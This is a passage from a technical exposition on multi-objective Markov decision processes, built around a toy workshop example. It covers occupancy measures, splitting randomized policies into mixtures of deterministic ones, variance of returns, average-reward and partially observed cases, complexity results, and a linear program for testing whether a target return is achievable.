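As a check, take an agent that rests at home with probability 2/3, otherwise travels, and always runs at the site. Its occupancy measure is (1, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0). Splitting at home gives two policies: rest, which makes 2 discounted visits to home, and run, which makes 1. Their weights are x(rest)/2 = 1/2 and x(travel)/1 = 1/2. So resting with probability 2/3 at each visit gives the same expected counts as choosing between rest and run by a fair coin toss at the start. The original policy and this mixture both return (3, 1.5).

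Denardo and colleagues credit Altman with an earlier explicit formula and give this simpler one. They also note that if π never visits y, any weights will do. Luo and Pappas give the formula in the other direction for average costs. If two deterministic policies differ only at y, and the first has mixing weight b, the stationary policy must choose the first one's action with probability

b q₁ / (b q₁ + (1 − b) q₂),

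where q₁ and q₂ are the long-run shares of time that the two policies spend at y. The discounted version has the same form, with discounted visits in place of long-run shares. For rest and run with b = 1/2, it gives 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, as it should.

Ortner gives a more general formula for average rewards. It uses n + 1 deterministic policies that differ only in n states, with two possible actions in each, to calculate the long-run distribution of any policy that randomizes in those states. With n = 1, it reduces to the splitting formula. With four or more states, the formula can fail by returning zero for every state, for example when all the policies have the same long-run distribution. Ortner left open whether a more general formula avoids this.

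### Splitting at several states

If a policy randomizes in several states, we could split it at the first state, split each resulting policy at the second, and so on, but the number of policies may double at every state. A policy that randomizes between two actions in each of 20 states could split into as many as 2²⁰ deterministic policies, or about a million, although Denardo and colleagues prove that 21 are enough.

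Suppose that an occupancy measure x uses M state-action pairs in k visited states, and let m = M − k be the number of extra actions. By their theorem, x is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of m + 1 different deterministic stationary policies, which can be ordered so that each differs from the next in exactly one state. The first can be any deterministic policy that uses only x's actions in the states that x visits. Some of the weights may be zero.

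The number m is also the dimension of the smallest face of the occupancy polytope that contains x. Carathéodory's theorem on convex hulls already gives the bound of m + 1 policies. The new part is the order of the list, in which each policy differs from the previous one by one action.

The algorithm removes one deterministic policy after another from x:

1. Choose a deterministic policy that uses only pairs with a positive count in x.
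2. In each state where several actions are left, divide the remaining count of the policy's action by the policy's visits to that state. The smallest of these ratios is the policy's weight.
3. Subtract that weight times the policy's counts from the remaining counts. At least one action is now used up.
4. Switch to another remaining action in that state, keep the rest of the policy, and return to step 2.
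5. Once only one state has several actions left, use the splitting formula to get the remaining weights.

A state that the current policy never visits places no limit on its weight.

The point x = (5/6, 0, 2/3, 1/3, 1/6) has four positive pairs in two states, so m = 2 and the list has three policies. If we start with "travel and run", its counts are 1 for travel and 1 for run, so the ratios are 2/3 at home and 1/3 at the site. The policy's weight is the smaller ratio, 1/3, which uses up the count for run. The next policy is "travel and go back", or shuttle. Only home still has two actions left, and the remaining count for travel is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Shuttle makes 4/3 visits to home, so its weight is (1/3)/(4/3) = 1/4. The last policy, "rest and go back", gets the remaining 5/12. These are the weights we began with, because the smallest face containing x is a triangle and each point of a triangle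 has only one set of weights.

The weights need not all be positive, as Denardo and colleagues show with the two-state process whose occupancy polytope is a square. With a discount factor of 1/2, an agent that chooses each action with probability 1/2 gives all four state-action pairs a count of 1/2. Again m = 2, so the theorem gives a list of three policies.

The list follows two sides of the square, from one corner through a neighbour to the opposite corner. The occupancy measure is the centre of the square, which lies on the diagonal between the two ends of the list, so the ends must have weight 1/2 each and the middle policy weight 0. In the algorithm, an action runs out in both states at once, and the middle policy is included only so that the actions change one at a time. We can leave out the middle policy, but then the two remaining policies differ in both states.

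Each round of the algorithm uses up at least one action, so it evaluates at most m + 1 policies. The journal version, *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (2012), uses the algorithm to solve constrained problems efficiently, by first computing an optimal randomized stationary policy and then splitting it into deterministic ones.

### How much randomization a return vector needs

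If only the expected return matters, the agent may need fewer policies. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions is a convex combination of at most d + 1 points of the set. With d metrics, a mixture of at most d + 1 deterministic stationary policies can therefore produce any achievable return vector, however many states there are.

To prove this, suppose a combination uses more than d + 1 points. We can then change the weights along some direction without changing their sum or the combined point. We move in this direction until a weight reaches zero, drop that point, and repeat until at most d + 1 points remain.

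In the workshop, an equal mixture of all four simple policies returns (2, 2.25). Craft's return is the sum of 5/12 of rest's, 1/3 of run's and 1/4 of shuttle's, so we can spread craft's weight over the other three in these proportions. Rest, run and shuttle then have weights 17/48, 1/3 and 5/16. We can also move weight from the other three to craft in the same proportions until rest's weight reaches zero, which leaves 0.85 on craft, 0.05 on run and 0.1 on shuttle. Both mixtures return (2, 2.25), and each uses three policies, the most needed for two metrics.

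A point on the boundary of the return set needs at most d policies, because each face of the boundary has dimension at most d − 1. For example, (4, 2) lies on the side between rest and run, so it needs only those two policies, with weights 1/3 and 2/3. The optimum for the nonlinear costs of Luo and Pappas is always on the Pareto front, so K deterministic policies suffice when there are K component costs.

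Some points need even fewer policies, and the return (2, 2) needs only one, craft. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau give the smallest number of policies as p + 1, where p is the lowest dimension of any face containing an occupancy measure with the given return. This many policies always suffice, but the formula can overstate the minimum. If the two metrics in the square example count the uses of the first action in each state, only the centre of the square returns (1/2, 1/2). Then p = 2 and the formula gives three policies, although two opposite corners are enough. The formula relies on the false converse in their theorem about faces.

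A randomized stationary policy can achieve any achievable return vector for d metrics with at most d extra actions, meaning actions beyond one per visited state. Requiring the d metrics to equal given values adds d rows to the flow equations. By the counting argument for vertices, every vertex of the remaining solution set then has at most d more positive entries than visited states. The stationary policy that reaches (2, 2) without crafting uses exactly two extra actions, one at home and one at the site.

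Constrained problems, in which the agent maximizes one expected return while keeping K others above given thresholds, have the same structure. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, prove that if any policy satisfies the constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most K extra actions. This holds even with countably many states. Some mixture of K + 1 deterministic stationary policies is also optimal, and Denardo and colleagues add that these policies can again be listed so that consecutive policies differ in one state. In the workshop's problem with an energy budget, K is 1. The stationary solution has one extra action, since it rests or travels with equal probability at home, and the mixed solution draws rest with probability 1/3 and run with probability 2/3.

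*Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that, for long-run averages, r + 1 deterministic policies suffice if the constraints that bind at the optimum span r dimensions. Constraints with slack therefore do not count towards r. Constraints that are rescaled versions of each other count once, such as a limit on energy use and a limit on the cost of that energy at a fixed price.

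These bounds extend beyond finite processes. In a general state space, a limit of mixtures need not be a finite mixture, so Carathéodory's theorem alone doesn't prove them. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau show that d + 1 deterministic stationary policies suffice for d metrics if the process reaches its absorbing set fast enough, uniformly over all policies. They take an extreme point of the set of occupancy measures with the required return and prove that it is a mixture of at most d + 1 extreme points of the set of all occupancy measures. They believe the result is new even for one metric. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove the K + 1 bound for undiscounted, nonnegative costs, even if the process never stops under some policies and their counts are infinite, as long as those policies are not optimal.

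The agent does not need to randomize if the process is atomless, meaning that no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after any transition. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs with Multiple Criteria*, prove that in such a process, every policy's return vector is also the return vector of a deterministic stationary policy. The agent can use the randomness in the state instead. For example, if the state includes a fresh and infinitely precise temperature reading, the agent can choose its action based on the later digits. A finite process always has atoms, so the theorem does not apply to it.

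A randomized stationary policy with only one extra action may still have to randomize every time it visits a state, forever. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore also construct optimal policies that may randomize and depend on the step number early on, but are deterministic and stationary from some step onwards. Randomization again adds at most K actions in total, and changing the rule over time also adds at most K.

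For the workshop's energy budget, such a policy randomizes only at step 0. It travels immediately with probability 1/3, and otherwise rests for one step and then travels. Either way, it runs forever after reaching the site. Travelling immediately returns (6, 3) and resting first returns (3, 1.5), so the expected return is (4, 2). The occupancy measure is (2/3, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 0), the same as under the other two solutions.

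### What a single run returns

These policies have the same expected return, but their realized returns, the discounted totals in a single run, differ. The mixed policy for the energy budget makes 6 parts or none. The policy with one toss at step 0 makes 6 or 3. Under the stationary policy, the agent may rest any number of times before it leaves, so it makes 6, 3, 1.5, … parts with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. The variance of the number of parts is 8 for the mixed policy, 32/7 ≈ 4.57 for the stationary policy, and 2 for the policy with one toss.

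No policy with an expected return of (4, 2) has a variance below 2. The point is on the side between rest and run, so the agent can only rest, travel and run, and every trajectory produces 6, 3, 1.5, … or no parts. None of these totals lies strictly between 3 and 6, so with a mean of 4, the variance is smallest when only 3 and 6 occur.

For (2, 2), the differences are larger because the agent may also craft:

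| Policy | Variance of parts | Variance of energy | Possible returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| craft | 0 | 0 | always (2, 2) |
| stationary: rest or travel, run or go back | 3.84 | 1.49 | infinitely many |
| mixed: rest, run or shuttle | 8 | 3 | (0, 0), (6, 3) or (0, 4) |

We can compute the mixed policy's variances from its three outcomes. The mean square of the number of parts is 1/3 × 36 = 12, and subtracting the squared mean of 4 gives a variance of 8. For energy, the mean square is 1/3 × 9 + 1/4 × 16 = 7, and subtracting the squared mean, also 4, gives a variance of 3.

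The stationary policy needs a recursion from Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. Xia shows that the variance of a discounted return is itself an expected discounted total, with discount factor γ² and a special reward. In state s, this reward is

h(s) = E( (r + γ V(s′))² ) − V(s)²,

where V is the policy's expected return from each state. It measures how much the next step can change the expected total. Xia derives the recursion for deterministic policies, but it also holds for randomized ones if the average E includes the choice of action.

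In the workshop, the stationary policy has an expected return of 2 from home and 6.5 from the site, for both metrics. At home, resting leaves an expected total of 1 and travelling leaves 3.25, so h(home) = 5/9 × 1² + 4/9 × 3.25² − 2² = 5/4 for both metrics. At the site, running leads to an expected total of 9.25 parts and going back to only 1, which gives h(site) = 121/8. For energy, the two totals are 6.25 and 7, so h(site) is only 1/8. With the discount factor γ² = 1/4, the policy makes 20/17 discounted visits to home and 8/51 to the site. The variances are therefore

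parts: 20/17 × 5/4 + 8/51 × 121/8 = 196/51 ≈ 3.84,

energy: 20/17 × 5/4 + 8/51 × 1/8 = 76/51 ≈ 1.49.

Neither the mixed policy nor the stationary one ever yields a return of (2, 2). To make exactly two parts without crafting, the agent would need running steps whose weights sum to 1/3. The only such sum of distinct powers of 1/2 is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, so the agent would have to run only at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. This is impossible, because an agent that runs at step 2 but not at step 3 goes back at step 3 and is at home at step 4, so it cannot run then.

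No condition on expected returns, linear or nonlinear, can separate the three policies, because V(π) is (2, 2) for all of them. Adding the expected number of handmade parts as a third metric separates craft, where it is 2, from the other two policies, where it is 0. But the mixed and stationary policies have the same occupancy measure, so their expected totals are equal for every metric.

Variance is different because squaring a total produces products of rewards from different steps. The average of such a product depends on how likely certain pairs of events are to occur in the same run. An occupancy measure does not contain these joint probabilities, so a limit on the variance is not just another row in the linear program over occupancies.

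Xia avoids the difficulty by fixing the expected return from every state, not only from the start. V is then known in advance, h becomes an ordinary reward for each state and action, and minimizing the variance becomes a standard single-reward problem. But this restriction rules out the randomization that an agent needs to reach many target returns, because it permits an action in state s only if r + γ V(s′) has expected value V(s). If the workshop's values are again 2 from home and 6.5 from the site, then at home resting gives 1 and travelling gives 3.25, so only crafting, which gives 2, is permitted. The stationary policy is excluded because it reaches an average of 2 at home by randomizing between resting and travelling.

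Work on multiple objectives distinguishes two ways to use a utility function, which turns a return vector into a single score. Under scalarized expected return (SER), the agent maximizes the utility of its expected return vector. Under expected scalarized return (ESR), it maximizes the expected utility of the return it realizes in each run. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) notes that the two coincide for linear utilities but can favour different policies for nonlinear ones. A target for the expected return is an SER criterion. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) illustrates the case for ESR with a patient whose treatment trades off a cure against side effects, and who cares about their own outcome, not the average over all patients.

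*AETDICE* (2026) explains that utilities for SER are typically concave, which favours balanced returns. Suppose the workshop's utility is the smaller of the two metrics. Under SER, the best policy draws run with probability 4/7 and shuttle with probability 3/7, for an expected return of (24/7, 24/7) and a score of about 3.43. But each draw returns either (6, 3) or (0, 4), with utilities 3 and 0, so under ESR the policy scores only 12/7, or about 1.71. An agent that travels, runs once, goes back and then crafts forever returns (3.25, 3.25) every time, so it scores 3.25 under both criteria.

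## What the polytope picture assumes

The results so far assume a finite process, a single discount factor below 1, and an agent that observes the state and may randomize. If one of these conditions changes, some of the results no longer hold. The return set often stays convex, because an agent can choose between policies at random at the start and remember which one it chose. But stationary policies may not achieve most of the returns in the set, and the set may be unbounded or have infinitely many corners.

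### Long-run averages

Suppose that returns are long-run averages per step instead of discounted totals. The agent starts at a base, where it earns (1, 0) for each step it stays. It can also leave for good, earning (0, 1) at that step and every later one. A stationary policy that never leaves averages (1, 0). One that leaves with positive probability at each step is certain to leave eventually, so it averages (0, 1). Stationary policies therefore reach only these two points, but tossing a fair coin at the start to decide whether to stay forever or leave immediately gives an expected average of (1/2, 1/2).

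The return set is still a polytope, the segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the formula for recovering a stationary policy fails. After the coin toss, the expected long-run shares are 1/2 for staying at the base, 1/2 for being away and 0 for leaving, because leaving happens at most once. The formula turns these shares into "always stay", whose average return is (1, 0).

Discounting hides the problem but does not quite remove it. If returns are multiplied by 1 − γ, a stationary policy reaches (1/2, 1/2) by leaving with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) at each step, which is 1/101 for γ = 0.99 and 1/1,001 for γ = 0.999. In the limit γ → 1, this probability is zero and the agent never leaves.

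If the agent can come back, stationary policies may at least get close. In the workshop, resting averages (0, 0) and running averages (6, 3). If the agent leaves home with probability ε and otherwise rests, and leaves the site with probability ε and otherwise runs, it spends half its time in each state. It averages (3 − 3ε, 1.5 + 1.5ε), which approaches the midpoint (3, 1.5) as ε shrinks. No stationary policy reaches the midpoint, because that would require moving between the two states without loss.

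The repair adds a second set of unknowns to the linear program. Let x(s, a) be the long-run shares and let y(s, a) be nonnegative auxiliary numbers, with x(s) and y(s) for their sums over actions. For every state s, the equations are

x(s) = Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′),

x(s) + y(s) = μ(s) + Σ P(s | s′, a′) y(s′, a′).

The first group of equations requires the long-run shares to balance, and the second connects those shares to the starting distribution. In the example, the equations give x(leave) = 0 and y(leave) = x(away), so y(leave) is the probability that the agent ever leaves. The first group alone would allow an average of (1, 0) even for an agent that starts away from the base and can never get there.

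Kallenberg proves that the vectors x that satisfy these equations for some y are exactly the long-run frequencies that policies can produce. If a policy's frequencies do not converge, each of their limit points counts. These vectors form the convex hull of the frequencies of deterministic stationary policies. The return set is therefore still a polytope, and each of its vertices is still achieved by such a policy.

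To construct a policy, Kallenberg's algorithm writes x as a weighted average of the frequencies of deterministic policies. At each step, the agent uses the action probabilities that the corresponding mixed policy would have in that state at that step. In the example, the agent leaves with probability 1/2 at step 0. If it is still at the base at step 1, the mixed policy must have drawn "stay", so the agent stays forever. Hordijk and Kallenberg's *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* gives an algorithm for the general case and conditions under which a stationary policy is enough. The earlier *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* handled several recurrent classes by splitting the linear program into smaller ones.

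One of Kallenberg's examples has three states with starting probabilities 4/16, 3/16 and 9/16. From the first state, the agent moves to the second or the third. The second state is permanent, and in the third the agent may stay or move to the second. The goal is to spend as much time as possible in the second state, but no more than half on average. Under the optimal policy, the agent moves from the first state to the second, and moves from the third to the second with probability 1/9 at the first step and never again. It then spends an average of 4/16 + 3/16 + 1/9 × 9/16 = 1/2 of its time in the second state. Under a stationary policy, the agent either ends up in the second state with certainty, which breaks the limit, or spends at most 7/16 of its time there.

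Kallenberg considers this algorithm impractical because it evaluates every deterministic policy, so he also gives a method that searches for a stationary solution. In 400 test problems, this method found an optimal stationary policy whenever one existed. *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* gives a simpler solution for an agent that must match given frequencies, in which the agent follows one stationary policy and switches to another at a random time.

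Even with the repair, a deterministic stationary policy need not be a vertex of the polytope, as it is in the discounted case. In another of Kallenberg's examples, the polytope of frequencies is a triangle, and one deterministic stationary policy lies at the midpoint of a side. All the stationary policies together cover only one side, half of another and the corner opposite the first side.

None of this happens under the unichain condition, which requires every stationary policy to have a single recurrent class. Suppose an agent away from the base returns with probability 1/10 at each step. The process is now unichain, and an agent that leaves the base with probability 1/12 averages (1/2, 1/2). Luo and Pappas show that stationary policies then reach every point of the polytope, and that the polytope doesn't depend on where the agent starts.

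With long-run averages, as with discounted returns, a policy can meet a target in expectation and miss it in every run. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek et al., 2014) therefore treats expectation and satisfaction as separate objectives, where satisfaction concerns the probability that a run's averages meet the target. In the workshop, an agent with unlimited memory can average (3, 1.5) in every run by resting for one step and running for one, then resting for two and running for two, and so on, so that trips take up a vanishing share of its time. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that constraints on expected frequencies can lead to a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle of optimality, while constraints on each run avoid this.

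### Undiscounted totals

If the workshop has no discounting and has an action "stop" at home that ends the process, the return set is unbounded, because an agent that crafts n times and then stops gets a return of (n, n). An agent that crafts forever gets an infinite return. The expected return can be infinite even if every run stops. For example, if the agent crafts once with probability 1/2, twice with probability 1/4, four times with probability 1/8 and so on, each possibility adds 1/2 to the expected number of parts.

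If a metric can be positive or negative, its expected total may not exist. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent either to a state where it gains one unit per step forever or to one where it loses one unit per step forever. The expected total is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) excludes undiscounted totals of such metrics from its theory for this reason.

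The flow equations also acquire false solutions. With γ = 1, the equation for the site is

x(run) + x(go back) = x(travel) + x(run).

The number of runs cancels, so it can take any value. In one solution, the agent stops immediately at home but also runs five times at the site, making 30 parts without ever going there. With discounting, the proof that every solution comes from a policy excluded such loops by showing that the size of the difference between two solutions is at most γ times itself, so it must be zero. When γ is 1, this bound holds for any difference, so the proof no longer excludes the loops.

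The result holds again for absorbing processes, which stop in finite expected time under every policy. Piunovskiy and Zhang recall that the expected stopping times then have a common upper bound, so the counts are bounded too. The proof works again because the difference between two solutions, carried forward through the transitions, shrinks to zero as the process stops. Acyclic processes, in which the agent can never return to a state, are a simple case. They stop after at most as many steps as there are states, and each count is the probability of using that state-action pair. Any finite-horizon process becomes acyclic if the state includes the step number.

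Piunovskiy and Zhang show that if only some policies stop, every extreme point of the set of finite occupancy measures still comes from a deterministic stationary policy, but these points no longer determine the set. For example, if crafting and stopping are the only actions, the finite returns form the ray of points (t, t) with t ≥ 0, whose only vertex is (0, 0), the return from stopping immediately.

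Recovering a stationary policy from finite counts can also fail. *Notes on equivalent stationary policies in Markov decision processes with total rewards* (1996) constructs processes in which no stationary policy has the same occupancy measure as a given nonstationary one. This failure can't happen with finitely many states. If a policy has finite counts, then from every state it visits, some sequence of actions it uses can lead to the end of the process. The recovered policy uses the same actions, so it also stops.

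### A different discount factor for each metric

Consider a process with one state and two actions. Action 1 gives one unit of the first metric, and action 2 gives one unit of the second. The first metric has discount factor 1/2 and the second has 0.9. Always using action 1 returns (2, 0), and always using action 2 returns (0, 10). A stationary policy that uses action 1 with probability p returns (2p, 10(1 − p)), so stationary policies achieve only the points on the segment between these two.

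An agent with memory can do better on both metrics by using action 1 first, since the first metric loses value faster:

| Uses of action 1 before switching to action 2 | Return |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 10) |
| 1 | (1, 9) |
| 2 | (1.5, 8.1) |
| 3 | (1.75, 7.29) |
| never switches | (2, 0) |

A stationary policy that returns 1 on the first metric returns only 5 on the second.

All these points are corners of the return set. With positive weights w₁ and w₂, action 1 is better at step t when w₁/w₂ exceeds (0.9/0.5)ᵗ = 1.8ᵗ. The optimal agent therefore uses action 1 for some number of steps and then switches to action 2, and every number of steps is the unique optimum for some weights. These corners approach (2, 0). With negative weights, the optimal agent uses action 2 first, so the lower boundary has corners at (1, 1), (0.5, 1.9) and so on, which approach (0, 10). The set is convex, but it isn't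 a polytope because it has infinitely many corners.

A single occupancy measure no longer determines the return, because each metric needs counts discounted by its own factor. For an agent that uses action 1 once and action 2 from then on, the discounted counts are (1, 1) with factor 1/2 and (1, 9) with factor 0.9. A stationary policy must use action 1 with probability 1/2 to match the first pair and with probability 1/10 to match the second, so it can't match both.

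Main and Randour analyse a similar example with factors 3/4 and 1/2. Reaching most of its corners again requires the agent to count up to some number before switching, and that number has no upper bound. The corners converge to (1, 2), which is also an extreme point but is not the only optimum for any weight vector, because the one line that touches the set there also contains (0, 2). The proof that vertices come from optimal policies therefore fails at this point. Main and Randour instead use lexicographic optimization, in which the agent maximizes one metric and then uses another to break ties. In the example, maximizing the second metric and then the first gives (1, 2).

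Part of the polytope picture still holds under a general theorem. If every policy has a finite expected return, then every achievable vector for d metrics is the expected return of a mixture of at most d + 1 deterministic policies, which may use memory. The theorem covers many metrics besides discounted sums, including probabilities of events and long-run averages.

For constrained problems with several discount factors, *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* (1995) proves that some optimal policy is deterministic and stationary from some step onwards. Before that step, the policy may randomize and depend on the step number, but randomization adds at most as many actions as there are constraints. The example suggests that the policy becomes deterministic and stationary because the metric with the larger discount factor outweighs the other late in the process,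 whatever the weights.

If an approximation is enough, we can cut the process off after T steps and include the step number in the state. The process is then acyclic, so its return set is a polytope even if each reward has its own discount. In the example, the rewards after 66 steps add less than 0.01 to either metric.

### Hidden states

Suppose that the workshop's agent can't tell whether it is at home or at the site. It has two actions. "Work" means crafting at home and running at the site, and "move" means travelling or going back. Discounting is again 1/2 for both metrics. A policy without memory has to move with the same probability m in both states. The flow equations then give

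parts = (1 − m)(2 + 14m)/(1 + 2m),

energy = 2 + 2m.

| Probability of moving | (parts, energy) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) |
| 1/4 | (2.75, 2.5) |
| 1/2 | (2.25, 3) |
| 1 | (0, 4) |

As m goes from 0 to 1, the return traces a curve from craft's return to shuttle's. This set has no interior, and it isn't convex because the midpoint (1, 3) is missing. Even for a single metric, the best policy may have to randomize. One deterministic policy makes 2 parts and the other makes none, but an agent that moves with probability about 0.23 makes about 2.75.

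The curve arises because the agent must use the same probabilities in both states, which requires

x(craft) x(go back) = x(travel) x(run).

This equation is quadratic, and its solutions form a curve within the occupancy polytope. The polytope is a triangle here because the agent can't rest. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* derives this condition for an agent that observes nothing and has two actions. When observations are more informative and every policy visits every state, the feasible occupancy measures satisfy the flow equations and further polynomial equations and inequalities. The degree of each polynomial depends on how many states the agent could confuse.

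When the agent only partly observes the state, finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general, even for one reward, and a local optimum may not be global. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* replaces the linear program with the problem of maximizing a linear function under polynomial constraints. The agent doesn't need to randomize after an observation that reveals the state.

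Memory can restore convexity. An agent can toss a coin once, remember the result, and use it to choose between always working and always moving, which gives an expected return of (1, 3). In this workshop, an agent that knows where it started and remembers how often it has moved always knows where it is, so it can achieve every return that an agent with full sight could achieve with the same actions.

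When transitions are random, the agent may remain uncertain about the state. It can treat its belief, a probability distribution over the states, as the state of a new process that it observes. But this process may have infinitely many states, and finding an optimal policy for an infinite horizon is undecidable in general. A more limited approach gives the agent a fixed number of memory states and adds them to the state of the world. The policy is then memoryless in the larger process, so the same polynomial methods apply.

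### Deterministic policies only

An agent restricted to deterministic stationary policies can reach only finitely many return vectors, such as the four in the workshop. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006) show in *Markov decision processes with multiple objectives* that, for discounted rewards, memoryless policies reach every Pareto-optimal point but may need to randomize. They also show how to decide in polynomial time whether any policy achieves a given vector. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) notes that their method reduces this question to linear programming. The question becomes NP-complete if the policy must be deterministic and stationary.

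A one-step process shows where the difficulty comes from. The agent starts in one of four states, with probabilities 2/18, 3/18, 5/18 and 8/18. In each state, it chooses to earn 0 or 1, and then the process ends. A deterministic policy has an expected return of exactly 1/2 only if some of the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 8 add up to 9, and none do. Deciding whether a list of positive integers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-complete. A randomized policy can achieve 1/2 without solving this problem, by tossing a fair coin in every state.

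Feinberg gives a different reduction in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once, and deciding whether a network has one is also NP-complete. To see the connection, let the states be n cities and the actions the roads out of each city. A deterministic stationary policy always takes the same road out of a city. If it first returns to the starting city after k steps, its discounted number of visits there is

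1 + γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + … = 1/(1 − γᵏ).

A deterministic stationary policy can't pass through any other city twice before returning to the start, so k = n only if the trip includes all the cities. The policy therefore hits the target 1/(1 − γⁿ) exactly when it follows a Hamiltonian cycle. With three cities and γ = 1/2, the target is 8/7. A mixed policy might hit this target without ever making a round trip through all three cities, for example by mixing a trip that returns after two steps, worth 4/3, with one that never returns, worth 1.

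Feinberg's paper also proves that finding an optimal stationary policy is NP-hard in constrained problems with several discount factors, even if the policy may randomize. Eshragh, Filar and colleagues (2020), in *Hamiltonian Cycles and Subsets of Discounted Occupational Measures*, use the connection in reverse, looking for Hamiltonian cycles among the extreme points of an occupancy-measure polytope. They show that extra constraints can remove many of the bases that don't correspond to Hamiltonian cycles.

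A mixed-integer program can search for deterministic policies by adding binary variables for the actions. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach after proving that the problem is NP-complete even for two objectives. It also allows policies limited memory by including the memory in the state.

A deterministic agent can achieve many more returns with unlimited memory, but there may still be gaps between them. For example, suppose there is a single state where the agent can choose a reward of 0 or 1 at each step. With γ = 1/2, it can achieve any return from 0 to 2 by choosing rewards that match the return's binary digits. With γ = 1/3, its return is at most 1/2 if its first reward is 0 and at least 1 otherwise, so it cannot achieve a return of 3/4.

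Nobody knows an algorithm that decides, for every rational discount factor, whether a given rational target is reachable in this way, according to *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026). Special cases, such as integer values of 1/γ, are solved. With γ = 2/5 and payments of 0 or 1, at most one choice at each step keeps the target within reach. We can follow these choices and compute what the agent still has to earn. If this amount leaves the possible range, the target is unreachable, and if it repeats, the agent can cycle forever and hit the target. But it may do neither, however many steps we compute. Bertrand and colleagues solve the related problem of finding the probability that a random run of a finite Markov chain has exactly the target sum. An agent that randomizes and only needs the right expected return avoids these difficulties, because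 it can achieve every value between the smallest and largest return.

### States without atoms

In an atomless process, the state supplies the randomness, so deterministic stationary policies reach every achievable return vector. Suppose the state is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses once between the reward vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it takes the first whenever the number is below 1/2, its expected return is (1/2, 1/2). Other thresholds give every other point on the segment between the two vectors.

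For one step and any number of metrics, this follows from Lyapunov's convexity theorem, which states that the possible values of an atomless vector-valued measure form a convex set. With many steps, a stationary policy has to use the same rule at every visit to a state, and changing the rule also changes which states the agent visits later. Feinberg and Piunovskiy show that a continuous path of occupancy measures connects any two deterministic stationary policies, and that every measure on the path comes from a deterministic stationary policy. For one metric, the returns along the path therefore include every value between those at its ends. The result for several metrics follows by induction on the number of metrics.

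*On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) drops the condition on atoms. A chattering policy of order k randomly picks one of k deterministic rules at each visit, with probabilities that may depend on the state. In uniformly absorbing processes, where the chance of a long run shrinks at a common rate for all policies, chattering policies of order d + 1 achieve every achievable return vector for d metrics. For finite processes, this adds nothing to the earlier bound of d extra actions in total, which already limits each state to d + 1 actions.

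This result also leads to a new proof for atomless processes. The proof starts with an extreme point of the set of occupancy measures that have a given return vector. If its policy randomized on a set of states with positive probability, we could split that set into any number of pieces and vary the action probabilities separately on each. With more than d pieces, some combination of these changes would leave all d returns the same, so the point would be halfway between two others with the same return vector. An extreme point must therefore come from a deterministic policy.

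## Where a target can lie

A target return vector lies outside the return set, at one of its vertices, on a larger face of its boundary or in its interior. No policy hits a target outside the set. Every policy that hits a target on the boundary also maximizes some weighted sum of the metrics, whether or not the designer intended this. A policy that hits an interior target maximizes no weighted sum, apart from sums that are equal for all policies. The workshop has an example of each case:

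| Target | Position | Weights for which it is optimal | Occupancy measures with this return |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | outside | none | none |
| (6, 3) | vertex | all between (1, −2) and (1, 6) | one |
| (3, 1.5) | side | positive multiples of (1, −2) | one |
| (2, 2) | interior | none | a whole segment |

The table leaves out the weights (0, 0), because every policy is optimal for them.

### The feasibility program

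To test a point g, we look for numbers x(s, a) that meet three conditions:

- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state-action pair;
- x satisfies the flow equations;
- Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) = g.

The last condition consists of one equation per metric. All the conditions are linear, so a linear program can find a solution or establish that there is none. A solution is an occupancy measure, and the formula π(a | s) = x(s, a)/x(s) turns it into a randomized stationary policy that achieves g. Chatterjee and colleagues ask whether a policy can reach or exceed a given vector, so their version has an inequality for each metric instead of an equation.

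For the target (2, 2), write b for x(go back). The equations then give

x = (5b, 2 − 12b, 4b, 2b, b),

and no entry is negative as long as b is between 0 and 1/6. At b = 0, the agent always crafts. At b = 1/6, x is the occupancy measure of the mixture of rest, run and shuttle. The simplex method returns one of these two ends, because it only visits corners of the set of solutions.

To find where g lies, we can modify the program by removing any states that the agent can't reach, replacing the condition x(s, a) ≥ 0 with x(s, a) ≥ t for every pair, and maximizing t, which may be negative. The target g is in the interior if the largest t is positive, on the boundary if it is zero, and outside if it is negative or the equations have no solution. In the workshop, the largest t is 2/13 for (2, 2), 0 for (3, 1.5) and −2/13 for (4, 1).

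The test works because a positive t means that some policy achieves g and takes every action with positive probability in every state. That policy's occupancy measure is then in the relative interior of the occupancy polytope, and a linear map sends the relative interior of a polytope onto the relative interior of its image.

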